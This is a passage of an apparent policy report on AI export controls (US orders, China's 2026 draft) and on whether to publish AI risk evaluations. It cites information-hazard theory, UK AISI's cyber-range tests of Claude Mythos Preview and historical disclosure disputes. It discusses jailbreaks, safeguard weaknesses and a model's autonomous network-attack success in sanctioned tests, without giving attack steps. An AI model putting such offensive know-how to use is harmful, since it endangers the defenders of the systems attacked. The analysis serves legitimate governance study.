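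Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had moved to put it on a supply-chain blacklist. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, a split appeals court later allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. Just Security noted speculation that officials had singled the company out. The timing gives some reason for suspicion, but the Amazon report gave officials a separate reason to act, and they lifted the order fairly quickly. Without the evidence officials relied on, outsiders cannot tell whether they would have treated another company's bypass the same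 way.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead identify the technical features that concern it, then publish a control that temporarily places models in 0Y521, a holding category of the control list. Companies could then check their own models against the entry before release. BIS could still act quickly against a new danger, but it would have to describe what it was controlling. BIS's November 2026 rule covered only chips and rented computing, so developers still had no published threshold for models.

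## Openly released models and China's draft export controls

A published threshold for models would still have a large gap, because some developers release their models openly. China's leading laboratories have done so for years. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed its own export controls on AI models, and the draft would treat open release, foreign data centres and ordinary chatbot use in three different ways.

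### Why release defeats a control

A licence requirement works only if the sender can comply with it. Anthropic could obey the June 2026 order within hours because every request to Fable 5 passed through computers it controlled. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot cut off access in this way. BIS could tell an American developer to take down its own copy, but a copy on a server in Jakarta would still work. A control on an open-weight model therefore has to be in place before the model is released.

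The legal exemption for published technology generally covers model weights, so a US developer that has lawfully published its weights usually needs no licence. The US AI Diffusion Rule tied its threshold to the largest published model, so a Chinese laboratory could in principle have loosened the rule by publishing a large enough model.

The Trump administration also left open models out of its testing scheme. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the unpublished framework for voluntary testing before release defines a covered frontier model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. A closed model would be kept in a high-security environment during a review of up to 30 days, with limits on which employees could use it and a log of everyone who did.

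Excluding open models from review is odd if the aim is to catch dangerous models, because a missed flaw does more lasting damage when the company can't withdraw the model, as it could with a closed one. The exclusion makes more sense as industrial policy, since the administration wants foreign developers to build on American models and a review would slow down the companies that offer them for free.

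### Arguments over open release

People who want to restrict open release base their case on the fact that it is irreversible. Anthropic could apply its new classifier to every user of Fable 5 at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone switch from the old one, and some users may already have removed the old version's safeguards through further training.

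Supporters of open models point to benefits for businesses and researchers. Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that businesses running a model on their own machines have more control over their data and costs, and can adapt the model to a particular task. They do not necessarily get the training data or an unlimited right to modify and redistribute the model. Researchers can test an open model without asking its developer, whereas the developer of a closed model can refuse them or set terms.

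Companies on both sides have money at stake. Nvidia, which is working with developers to widen access to open models, sells chips to the people who run them. Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses some customers to free ones.

A restriction would be most effective if it stopped the release of the first public model with a given dangerous ability. Once an equally capable model is available for download, withholding another mainly affects whose model foreigners use. Open models lag behind closed ones, which may give companies enough time to fix software flaws. The delay helps much less with biological weapons, because a software update can't protect people from a pathogen.

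### What the Chinese draft would control

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Officials first added AI technologies such as text recognition and personalised recommendation in August 2020, while the first Trump administration was forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. An exporter of restricted technology needed initial approval before negotiating and a final permit before transferring the technology, according to Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020). Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, said the rules also covered transfers abroad within one company.

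On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions, of which 23 concern AI. The others cover medicine and solar power. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts 6 AI technologies on the prohibited side and 17 on the restricted side. A company could not export the first group at all and would need a licence for the second. The main entries, as the law firm Akin lists them in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), are these:

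| Field | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data" |
| Model capability | None | Core technology of the largest or highest-ranked models |
| Hacking | AI that writes and disguises malicious code able to attack critical systems | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, above set benchmarks |
| Agents | High-performance agents for defence, critical infrastructure or core government systems | Planning, tool use and cooperation between agents, above set levels |
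| Hardware | None | Some AI and memory chip designs; techniques for linking more than 10,000 AI chips |

The restricted list also includes voice identification and translation between Chinese and ethnic minority languages, above certain levels of performance.

The technologies in the two columns differ partly in what they are for. Defenders and attackers both search for software flaws, so a company could still apply to export a tool that finds them. Malicious code that evades detection has fewer legitimate uses.

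### The size, computing and ranking tests

The capability entry matters most to developers of general-purpose models. It covers the weights as well as source code, architecture, intermediate versions saved during training, and methods for training a model or running it faster. A model falls under the entry if it meets any one of three tests:

C ≥ 10²⁶, or N ≥ 2 × 10¹², or a place in the global top ten,

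where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and N is the number of parameters, the learned numbers that make up the model. The American rule of January 2025 used only computing.

When the draft appeared, no Chinese model had reached its computing threshold. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest, a fifth of the threshold. However, four Chinese models had at least two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

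The two tests diverge because many Chinese laboratories use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on each piece of text. A common rule of thumb for training is

C ≈ 6 × Nₐ × D,

where Nₐ is the number of parameters active at one time and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. One of the four models is called Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, a name that indicates 2.4 trillion parameters with 95 billion active. By this rule, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. If all its parameters were active, about 7 trillion tokens would be enough. A computing threshold alone would therefore miss some of China's largest models.

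Counting parameters also has a weakness, since a laboratory chooses the number and could stop just short of two trillion. Doing so would conflict with Alibaba's plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

The top-ten test is much vaguer. Officials would look at public rankings by major Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large platforms at the time of export. A model could qualify through its overall performance, a specialised skill, usage, safety, training efficiency or something else. Including safety is particularly strange, because a model could then need a licence for being unusually safe. As ChinaTalk points out, the draft names no ranking body, and existing rankings often disagree. A company could therefore find that a small model needs a licence because it ranked in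 the top ten on one list.

### How training data could restrict a model

A model can also need a licence because of its training data. China's internet regulator defines "important data" as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. "Core data" is a more sensitive class. The Straits Times presents important data and the two-trillion-parameter threshold as a single condition, but both law firms list them separately. On their reading, a small model trained on important data would need a licence.

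Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that the rule would apply even if the data never left China. Suppose a company trains a model on important data in Shanghai and sends only the weights to a customer in Dubai. The company might still need a licence, because the weights contain what the model learned from the data.

The draft has two exceptions to this test. The first covers important data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The second applies if important data made up no more than 0.1 percent of the data used, and only if:

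- the data did not substantially improve the ability to develop core technology in the field concerned,
- the developer took the necessary security measures, and
- the model does not reproduce the data in its answers.

For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, 0.1 percent is 20 billion tokens, which could include a great deal of sensitive text. But neither exception exempts a model that meets one of the capability tests.

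### Open release and deployment abroad

China's draft export controls would not cover technology already in the public domain, such as through an open-source release or an academic paper. But a developer that wants to publish a restricted model would use "automatic licensing", which allows exports upon registration, according to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

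An automatic licence takes a developer little time to obtain, but officials would still learn of each release beforehand and would have a procedure to use if they later wanted to stop some releases. Publication would also leave some information undisclosed. Chinese laboratories that publish weights usually keep their training code and data-preparation methods private, and the draft would restrict the code of the largest models even after their weights were public.

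Companies that keep their weights private would face different rules depending on how they serve foreign customers:

- Sending the weights to a foreign customer is an export and needs a licence.
- Copying them to the company's own cloud abroad is also an export, but may qualify for an automatic licence.
- Answering foreign users through an API, app or website is not an export of the model.
- Putting a lightweight version on a user's device is not an export either, though the ministry has not defined "lightweight" precisely.

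A Chinese company that wants faster service in Brazil might therefore register a copy for its own data centre there, or leave the model in China and accept slower answers.

### Registration, comments and the final text

The two ministries accepted comments on the draft until November 15, 2026, and had published no final text by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated December 1, says the final scope is still to be determined. Two days later, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

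One requirement took effect immediately. Since October 16, companies have had to register before they export any technology on the draft list, including exports already under way. This covers selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad, and any change that puts its owner under foreign control. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such a requirement.

In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese maker of AI agents that had moved to Singapore, but Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. ChinaTalk expects that under the new rule on foreign control, a similar deal would need an export licence even if the company had moved its headquarters abroad.

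Registration has not stopped open releases so far. A social media account run by China's state broadcaster said on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The state had an interest in reassuring developers, and two quick approvals are weak evidence of how officials would treat a model they considered dangerous. The draft gives laboratories a reason to publish large models before the rules are final.

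### Beijing's reasons and other explanations

The Commerce Ministry says it wants to keep AI "safe and controllable". Its main example of a danger is AI that writes malicious code, which terrorists or criminals could use against power grids, defence systems or government networks. It says the revision is routine and targets no country, and it describes automatic licensing as support for open-source development. In a statement reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry also says it consulted major companies before publishing the draft. This fits a July 2026 Reuters report about talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

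Many outside observers see the draft as an attempt to protect technologies in which China has become strong. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that it was "more than routine maintenance" and showed that Beijing would not be idle while relations with the West were steadier. ChinaTalk regards the catalogue as a list of technologies that give China leverage over other countries. *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, welcomed this leverage and argued that China now had bargaining chips to set against American controls on hardware. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told KSL that the draft could be a response to Western countries' own "sovereignty requirements" on technology.

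The list partly supports each account. Safety is a good reason to ban exports of malicious-code tools, but it does not explain why a model's training efficiency should count, or why solar cells appear in the same announcement. A wish for leverage explains those choices better. But a government that mainly wanted to keep its best models at home probably would not promise automatic licences to companies that release them freely. The draft may be meant to let officials monitor exports and decide later which to stop. The early registration requirement is consistent with that, although it would also help a government that was still undecided.

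Foreign users have to plan for that uncertainty. A firm in India that has already downloaded a Qwen model can keep running it, but it cannot be sure that Alibaba will be able to publish the next one.

### Does answering a foreign user count as an export?

The June 2026 order to Anthropic assumed that remote access to a model counts as an export. China's Commerce Ministry says that remote access to restricted models does not, because the test is whether the technology itself leaves China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal reason, much as BIS did in its earlier opinions on cloud software, that the customer receives answers but not the technology that produces them.

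While the June order was in force, Anthropic needed a licence to let a programmer in Toronto use Fable 5. Under the Chinese draft, Moonshot could let her use Kimi K3 on a server in Beijing without a licence, even though the model is above the parameter threshold. Moonshot would need a licence to send her the weights if it had kept them private. The June order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, whereas the ministry's test depends on whether technology crosses the border.

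Leaving API access out of the controls suits a government that wants to protect technology and still let its companies sell services. It does less to serve the ministry's stated aim of keeping dangerous abilities from malicious users. Someone who wants help breaking into a network can get it from a model's answers without having the weights, which is the best argument for the American position. The omission also leaves distillation uncontrolled. Beijing may worry less about that than Washington does, since it is usually American companies that accuse Chinese laboratories of copying.

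However, the ministry's answer mentions only restricted models. The draft would prohibit exports of models "provided as services" after training on core data, and the ministry has not explained whether a Chinese company could let foreigners query such a model over the internet. Jincheng Tongda & Neal also warn that a company could still need a licence if it handed over controlled technical material while providing an API service.

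## What a published risk report reveals, and earlier attempts to restrict publication

Neither the United States nor China requires a licence to publish a description of what an AI model can do, so officials who worry about such descriptions need other ways to make writers withhold information. The information worth withholding depends on who reads a risk report and what they can do with it.

### Information hazards

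The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this kind of danger its usual name. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Several of his categories apply to risk reports:

- **Data hazard:** specific details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. In a risk report, this could be a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards.
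- **Idea hazard:** a general idea is dangerous because a capable reader can work out the details. Sometimes it is enough to show that something is possible.
- **Attention hazard:** the information is already public, but pointing to it saves an adversary from searching through countless other ways to do harm.
- **Enemy hazard:** the information makes an opponent stronger, as when a rival army obtains the plans of a new weapon.

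Deleting details from a report removes only the data hazard. If UK AISI blacked out every prompt, readers would still learn that a model can take over a simulated company network. Secrecy can also draw attention to what it hides. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Bostrom did not try to weigh these harms against the benefits of information, and he thought the best response was often to do nothing. His list helps an editor notice what could go wrong with a report, but it is not an argument for secrecy.

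### The parts of a risk report

| Part | Attacker | Rival state | Defender | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability finding | Which model to seek access to | The size of the other side's lead | The urgency of repairs | Whether the model needs closer scrutiny | What companies have built |
| Test method | How to set up the model, and at what cost | A way to measure its own models | A way to test its own systems | Grounds for trusting the result | A chance for independent experts to check it |
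| Transcripts | Possibly working attack steps | Material for training its own models | Signs of an attack to watch for | Evidence behind the score | Concrete examples |
| Safeguard weaknesses | A way round the safeguards | The same, and a way to copy the model | A list of repairs, if it runs the model | Whether the release was reasonable | How far to trust the product |
| Thresholds | Very little | What its opponent considers dangerous | Warning of when to prepare | A promise to hold the company to | The risk the company accepts |
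| Incident details | A method that worked, and how it failed | What the developer can detect | Traces to look for in its own records | Whether anyone broke a rule | Who suffered harm |

Safeguard weaknesses are the easiest part to justify withholding. A working jailbreak gives an attacker nearly everything they need, while the public mainly needs to know how often the safeguards failed. There is a stronger case for publishing thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer has promised to add protections or stop. An attacker can do little with a threshold, and a regulator who does not know it cannot tell whether the company kept its promise. Monitoring thresholds are an exception, because if a company suspends accounts after a certain number of suspicious questions, publishing that number helps people stay below it.

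Transcripts are the hardest part to judge. A transcript records everything the model wrote and did during a test, so outsiders can check whether the model solved a task or exploited a mistake in the test. It may also contain a complete attack. An evaluator can publish selected extracts, but readers then have to trust that the evaluator chose them fairly.

### Weighing attackers' gains against defenders'

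*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposed a way to judge whether publishing research does more to cause misuse or to prevent it. Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether potential attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether they could use it. Those who gain most are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A state with a large hacking agency can run its own tests and gains little from reading someone else's. A novice also gains little, unless the publication includes a tool that works without much skill.

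Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same questions about defenders, and then three more:

1. How many more people will work on a solution because of the publication?
2. Does an effective solution exist?
3. How hard is it to get everyone to adopt it?

Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge does badly on this test because it brings a state closer to a nuclear bomb without helping anyone protect against one.

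They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They counted only effects on security, not the other benefits of open science. They were also writing about research that might come with code or model weights. A risk report rarely includes either, so an attacker has to supply much more to use it.

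They also reject the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This rule is sensible for people who can agree on a norm, but it is less convincing between rival countries. If Britain stayed silent about a model, a Chinese laboratory that released a similar one six months later would not have to do the same.

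### Sorting UK AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and about a week later the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which covers two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag tasks, a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, it attacks a whole simulated network. One range, called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control, and UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours for it.

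| Item | Who gains most | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 73 percent of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025 | Defenders, regulators and rival developers | It shows the speed of progress without giving a method |
| Full control of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts | Defenders and regulators | It shows that a model can join many separate steps into one attack |
| An average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6 | Rival states and developers | It measures the distance between two named models |
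| A budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, with results still improving at that limit | Attackers and defenders | Both learn that spending more produces better results |
| Failure on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment | Nobody very much | The model got stuck on the ordinary computers in the range, so its skill with industrial equipment remained unknown |
| No active defenders in the ranges and no penalty for setting off alarms | Regulators and the public | It limits what anyone can conclude from the scores |
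| Advice on updates, access controls and logging | Defenders | Organisations can act on it at once |

UK AISI's post contains no prompts, transcripts or attack code, though the institute describes the range in more detail in a separate paper. An attacker could learn from the post that Mythos Preview was worth having, but Anthropic had already said so and had not released the model to the public. The post therefore seems to have given attackers little useful information. Nobody has measured how many defenders acted on it.

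The published limits matter because the success rate is easy to misread. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.3, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − 0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

Ten attempts may not make an attacker almost certain to succeed against a real company, because an early failure may set off an alarm and someone may lock the attacker out before the second attempt. UK AISI said that it could not be sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Bostrom noted that the danger can come from information being incomplete, in which case the remedy may be to publish more.

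Readers can also judge how strong the evidence is because UK AISI gave the number of attempts. With 3 successes in 10, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. In May, the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. If the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, chance alone would produce an improvement at least that large nearly one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is more convincing evidence of progress because no model had completed that range before.

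The token budget shows how one fact can help both sides. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) relays the writer Drew Breunig's inference that if a model keeps finding flaws for as long as someone pays for it, defenders have to spend more on finding them than attackers do. A security manager could cite this when asking for a larger budget.

### Arguments for withholding

The usual argument for secrecy is that a report can provide uplift, meaning extra ability for someone who wants to do harm. If a government publishes how it got a model to help with a biological weapon, others can follow the same steps. This is a good reason to remove those steps but a weak reason to suppress the whole report, since a score or a threshold gives almost no uplift. A cautious official could reply that nobody can predict which seemingly harmless details an expert could combine into something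 dangerous.

Officials may also want to hide from rivals what is possible, because a laboratory that knows an approach has worked can invest in it with confidence. But developers announce their achievements themselves. When Anthropic presented Mythos Preview, it also launched Project Glasswing, at a cost of more than $100 million, according to Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities*. After that, a government could not have kept the model's cyber abilities secret by saying nothing. The case for secrecy is stronger when government testers discover something the developer has not announced, particularly if they used classified knowledge to do so.

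A third concern is that a report can expose what the state can detect. If officials explain how they caught a foreign intelligence service using a model, that service will change its methods. Developers who know the test questions can also train a model to answer them. Evaluators can deal with this by describing a test without publishing its questions, as CAISI did when it gave DeepSeek's V4 Pro a private programming test. Incidents are harder to report safely, because even a vague description may show which accounts or networks the investigators were watching.

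Semafor's opinion column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* gave arguments for and against publication. It said that governments do not approve medicines or test cars in secret, because secrecy would not inspire confidence, but that they would still want to keep knowledge about cyber attack and defence private because it has strategic value. Officials in Washington chose secrecy in June 2026, when they told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

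People who decide what to keep secret may benefit from the secrecy. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that access to classified information is the main source of many insiders' power. Their warnings may still be true, but this conflict of interest is a reason to have outsiders review them.

### Arguments for publishing

Publication lets outsiders check what companies claim about their own products. Anthropic profits if customers believe its model, Mythos Preview, is uniquely capable, and sceptics accused it of exaggerating. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and that the release of GPT-5.5 had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI could examine the dispute because enough of the evidence was public. Willison thought UK AISI's results supported Anthropic's claims.

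Even if a government lets a few cleared experts check a test in private, nobody outside that group can correct it. Suppose a mistake in a task lets a model that is bad at hacking pass. A graduate student in another country may notice the mistake if the evaluators publish the task. Otherwise, it may stay in every later test that reuses the task. Developers who see the secret result will protest if it makes their model look too dangerous, but they have much less reason to look for errors in a result that allows them to sell it. Private review would therefore tend to correct only the mistakes that make models look more dangerous than they are.

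Confidentiality also makes it harder to tell whether the government asked the right questions. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the administration had still not published its testing framework. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say who had taken part.

The main security argument for publishing is that defenders who know what a model can do can set priorities before attackers get it. A government or developer could warn selected defenders privately, as Anthropic does through Project Glasswing. This protects large software makers and some critical infrastructure, but a small hospital or a town council is unlikely to be included. According to UK AISI, Mythos Preview could attack small and weakly defended networks. Private warnings would therefore often miss the organisations most exposed to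 such attacks.

Publication also puts pressure on developers, since a bad safety score can drive away customers. However, government testing is largely voluntary in the United States and Britain, so a company that expects embarrassing results may give testers less access next time. Publishing capability scores can also push developers in the wrong direction, because a frightening result in hacking tests advertises the model's skill.

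People who bear a risk have a claim to know about it and to influence how much of it their government accepts. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, told CBS News that the public has "a right to know" how the government interprets the law here. The usual reply, that voters can debate a danger without the technical details, holds for disputes about how much risk to accept. But to judge whether the government's tests are any good, people need to know how they work.

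### The hydrogen bomb article (1979)

A federal judge considered several of these arguments in 1979, when *The Progressive*, an American political magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, said all his information came from unclassified sources. The government replied that some of it had never appeared in public, and that public facts can become dangerous when combined.

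In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin stopped publication of the article. He thought it might help a medium-sized country "by-pass blind alleys" in building a bomb, although the article alone would not be enough, since a bomb also takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. He cited French physicists in the 1930s who overlooked an elementary point about chain reactions that no one else noticed for about a year.

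Warren relied mainly on what he called a "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, which a later court could repair, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could repair. He also saw no reason the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. The same reasoning can make almost any restriction look justified if a judge compares it with annihilation without asking how likely annihilation is.

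The injunction failed within months. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, listing published sources that revealed the secret, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. A private citizen's letter on the subject also reached the press. The government then dropped the case, an appeals court cancelled the injunction, and the magazine published the article in November. While the injunction was in force, Warren wrote an opinion on the magazine's request to lift it, but the government classified the opinion and did not let the defendants read it, so they could not answer his reasons.

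No higher court decided whether Warren was right. His ruling also depended on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons from the moment someone creates it, even someone who has never worked for the government. Warren called this specific law the most vital difference between his case and the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. Congress has passed no similar law for AI capabilities in general. The government would therefore find it harder to stop an American company or researcher from publishing a risk report, unless the report contained nuclear secrets or other classified information.

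### Encryption code and the exemption for published information

American restrictions on encryption software in the 1990s also led to lawsuits. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, with a paper and instructions. The State Department restricted the program and the instructions. After he sued, the department clarified in 1995 that the paper needed no licence.

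The Commerce Department later took over these controls. In May 1999, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). The panel found that the export rules violated the First Amendment because they made people obtain a licence before publishing, and because source code, as cryptographers use it, is a form of expression. In September, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) withdrew the ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place.

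Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to post encryption programs online for his students. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, also held that the First Amendment protects source code. It sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new rules, without deciding whether the licence requirement was lawful.

The two cases strongly suggest that code is speech, but they produced no final ruling on export licences for publishing it. They are more useful to the writer of a risk report than to someone who wants to publish model weights. Programmers read source code to exchange ideas, but nobody reads the billions of learned numbers in a model that way. A risk report is ordinary prose, like Bernstein's paper, and the officials who insisted on a licence for his program agreed that the paper did not need one.

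The exemption for published information protects most such writing without a court case. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* limits it to unclassified technology and software. According to guidance from Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory in California, the public must be able to get the information, for example from a library, an open conference or a website, without restrictions on passing it on. BIS also treats a manuscript sent to a foreign editor or reviewer as published if the author intends to make it public once the journal accepts it.

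The exclusion for published information has exceptions for some encryption software and for technology used to make firearms, but none for AI. The exclusion does not cover results that the government has classified, or a report that a company sends to a few people under a confidentiality agreement. Most of an unpublished risk report would probably still need no licence, because a test score is rarely the kind of technical information that the EAR control.

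### The bird flu papers (2011–2012)

The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier had to get an export licence to publish his research on H5N1 bird flu. In 2011 he and his colleagues in Rotterdam altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for flu in humans. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin did similar work, and both groups sent papers to leading journals.

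American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel, for advice. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that the board voted unanimously in December 2011 that the journals should publish the papers only if they left out the details needed to repeat the experiments. It judged that the risk of misuse outweighed benefits such as better vaccines and monitoring of wild birds. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power to enforce this. The board dropped its objection in March 2012, after the scientists had revised their papers.

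The Dutch government had a stronger tool in EU export rules, which require a licence to send certain sensitive technology out of the Union. The rules exempt basic research but not applied research. Dutch ministers said that Fouchier needed a licence to send his paper to the American journal *Science*. He refused at first. "We do not want to create a precedent here," he said in CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He could have faced up to six years in prison, and he eventually applied. The government granted the licence in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June.

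His employer then challenged the licence requirement in court. A district court upheld it in 2013, but an appeals court annulled that ruling in 2015 on procedural grounds, because a researcher who had received a licence had nothing left to sue over. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that the courts never finally decided whether the work was basic research, or whether the government had been entitled to require a licence.

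Fouchier's case shows that a European state can use export law to make a scientist ask permission to publish, whereas American rules exempt manuscripts sent to foreign journals. It also shows how hard it is to control publication at a border. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity expert, said that a paper in a Dutch journal would not formally need a licence, even though people around the world might be able to read it within minutes.

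Van der Bruggen also thought the discussion had started too late. Fouchier had met every safety rule for the experiment, and the dispute began only when he wanted to publish. A Dutch science academy proposed a permanent commission to advise researchers from the funding stage onward, but the government declined in 2014. AI evaluators could likewise agree with a developer or government, before a test starts, on which kinds of results they will publish.

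### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 (2019)

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible text. It described what the model could do but withheld the weights of the larger versions, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. This was nearly the opposite of keeping test results secret, since OpenAI made the danger public. OpenAI called its plan to publish the versions in stages "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

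Two master's students at Brown University soon built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding the weights was futile. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and argued that defenders needed such a model to learn to detect its output. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019.

The students showed that a determined copier could defeat the delay, but other attackers might not have made the effort. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging all wrongdoers by the most capable ones. GPT-2 was also cheap to copy compared with training a frontier model in 2026, which costs far more than two students could pay. The episode produced no rule, but it set a precedent for announcing a model and declining to release it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

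### Coordinated disclosure and where it stops working

OpenAI had borrowed its term from a compromise that computer security researchers have used for years. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure works roughly like this:

1. A researcher finds a flaw in a program and reports it privately to the company that makes it.
2. The company writes a patch, often within weeks.
3. Users install the patch, in many cases automatically.
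4. The researcher publishes the flaw so that others can learn from it. If the company has done nothing by a deadline, the researcher may publish anyway.

The secrecy is temporary, and the deadline stops the company from using it to avoid fixing the flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that the arrangement usually favours defenders because a patch is fairly easy to write, removes the flaw completely and spreads quickly. Attackers might well have found the flaw on their own, so hiding it for longer would protect users less than repairing it.

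Jailbreaks of closed models fit this pattern best. A researcher can report one to the developer, who can change the model for every customer at once, as Anthropic did with its new classifier for Fable 5. The fix is less complete than a software patch, since someone may find another way around it. There is also no settled rule about who should be told first. When a report about Fable 5 reached officials in June 2026, they issued an order that took the model off the market. A developer that expects such a response has less reason to invite researchers to look for jailbreaks.

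The comparison is weaker for open-weight models, whose users may never install a repair, and weaker still for a model's capabilities. Anthropic could not remove Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws without making the model less useful. Defenders have to repair the software the model can attack, which thousands of companies maintain. They can still report and patch each flaw in the usual way, but there is no single company to notify about the ability to find them.

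Some misuse of AI also exploits human habits, which a software update cannot fix. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice and could not easily stop. Automatic detection may help, but attackers can use it too. When the Grover team filtered the model's articles through its own detector, those that passed were harder to detect unless the researchers retrained the detector on many of them.

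The compromise also depends on a fix being ready when the deadline arrives. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and no delay would have changed that. A report on how a model helps someone make a virus poses the same problem if no vaccine exists. Keeping the report secret for three months would protect people during that time, but it would be just as dangerous when published.

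## How the US government stopped publishing its model evaluations

In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing unit, to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Over the next two months the administration wrote new rules for testing models before release and kept those secret too. Officials have a good case for hiding some test material, but their case for hiding the rules is weaker, and they have explained it only briefly.

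### What CAISI published before June 2026

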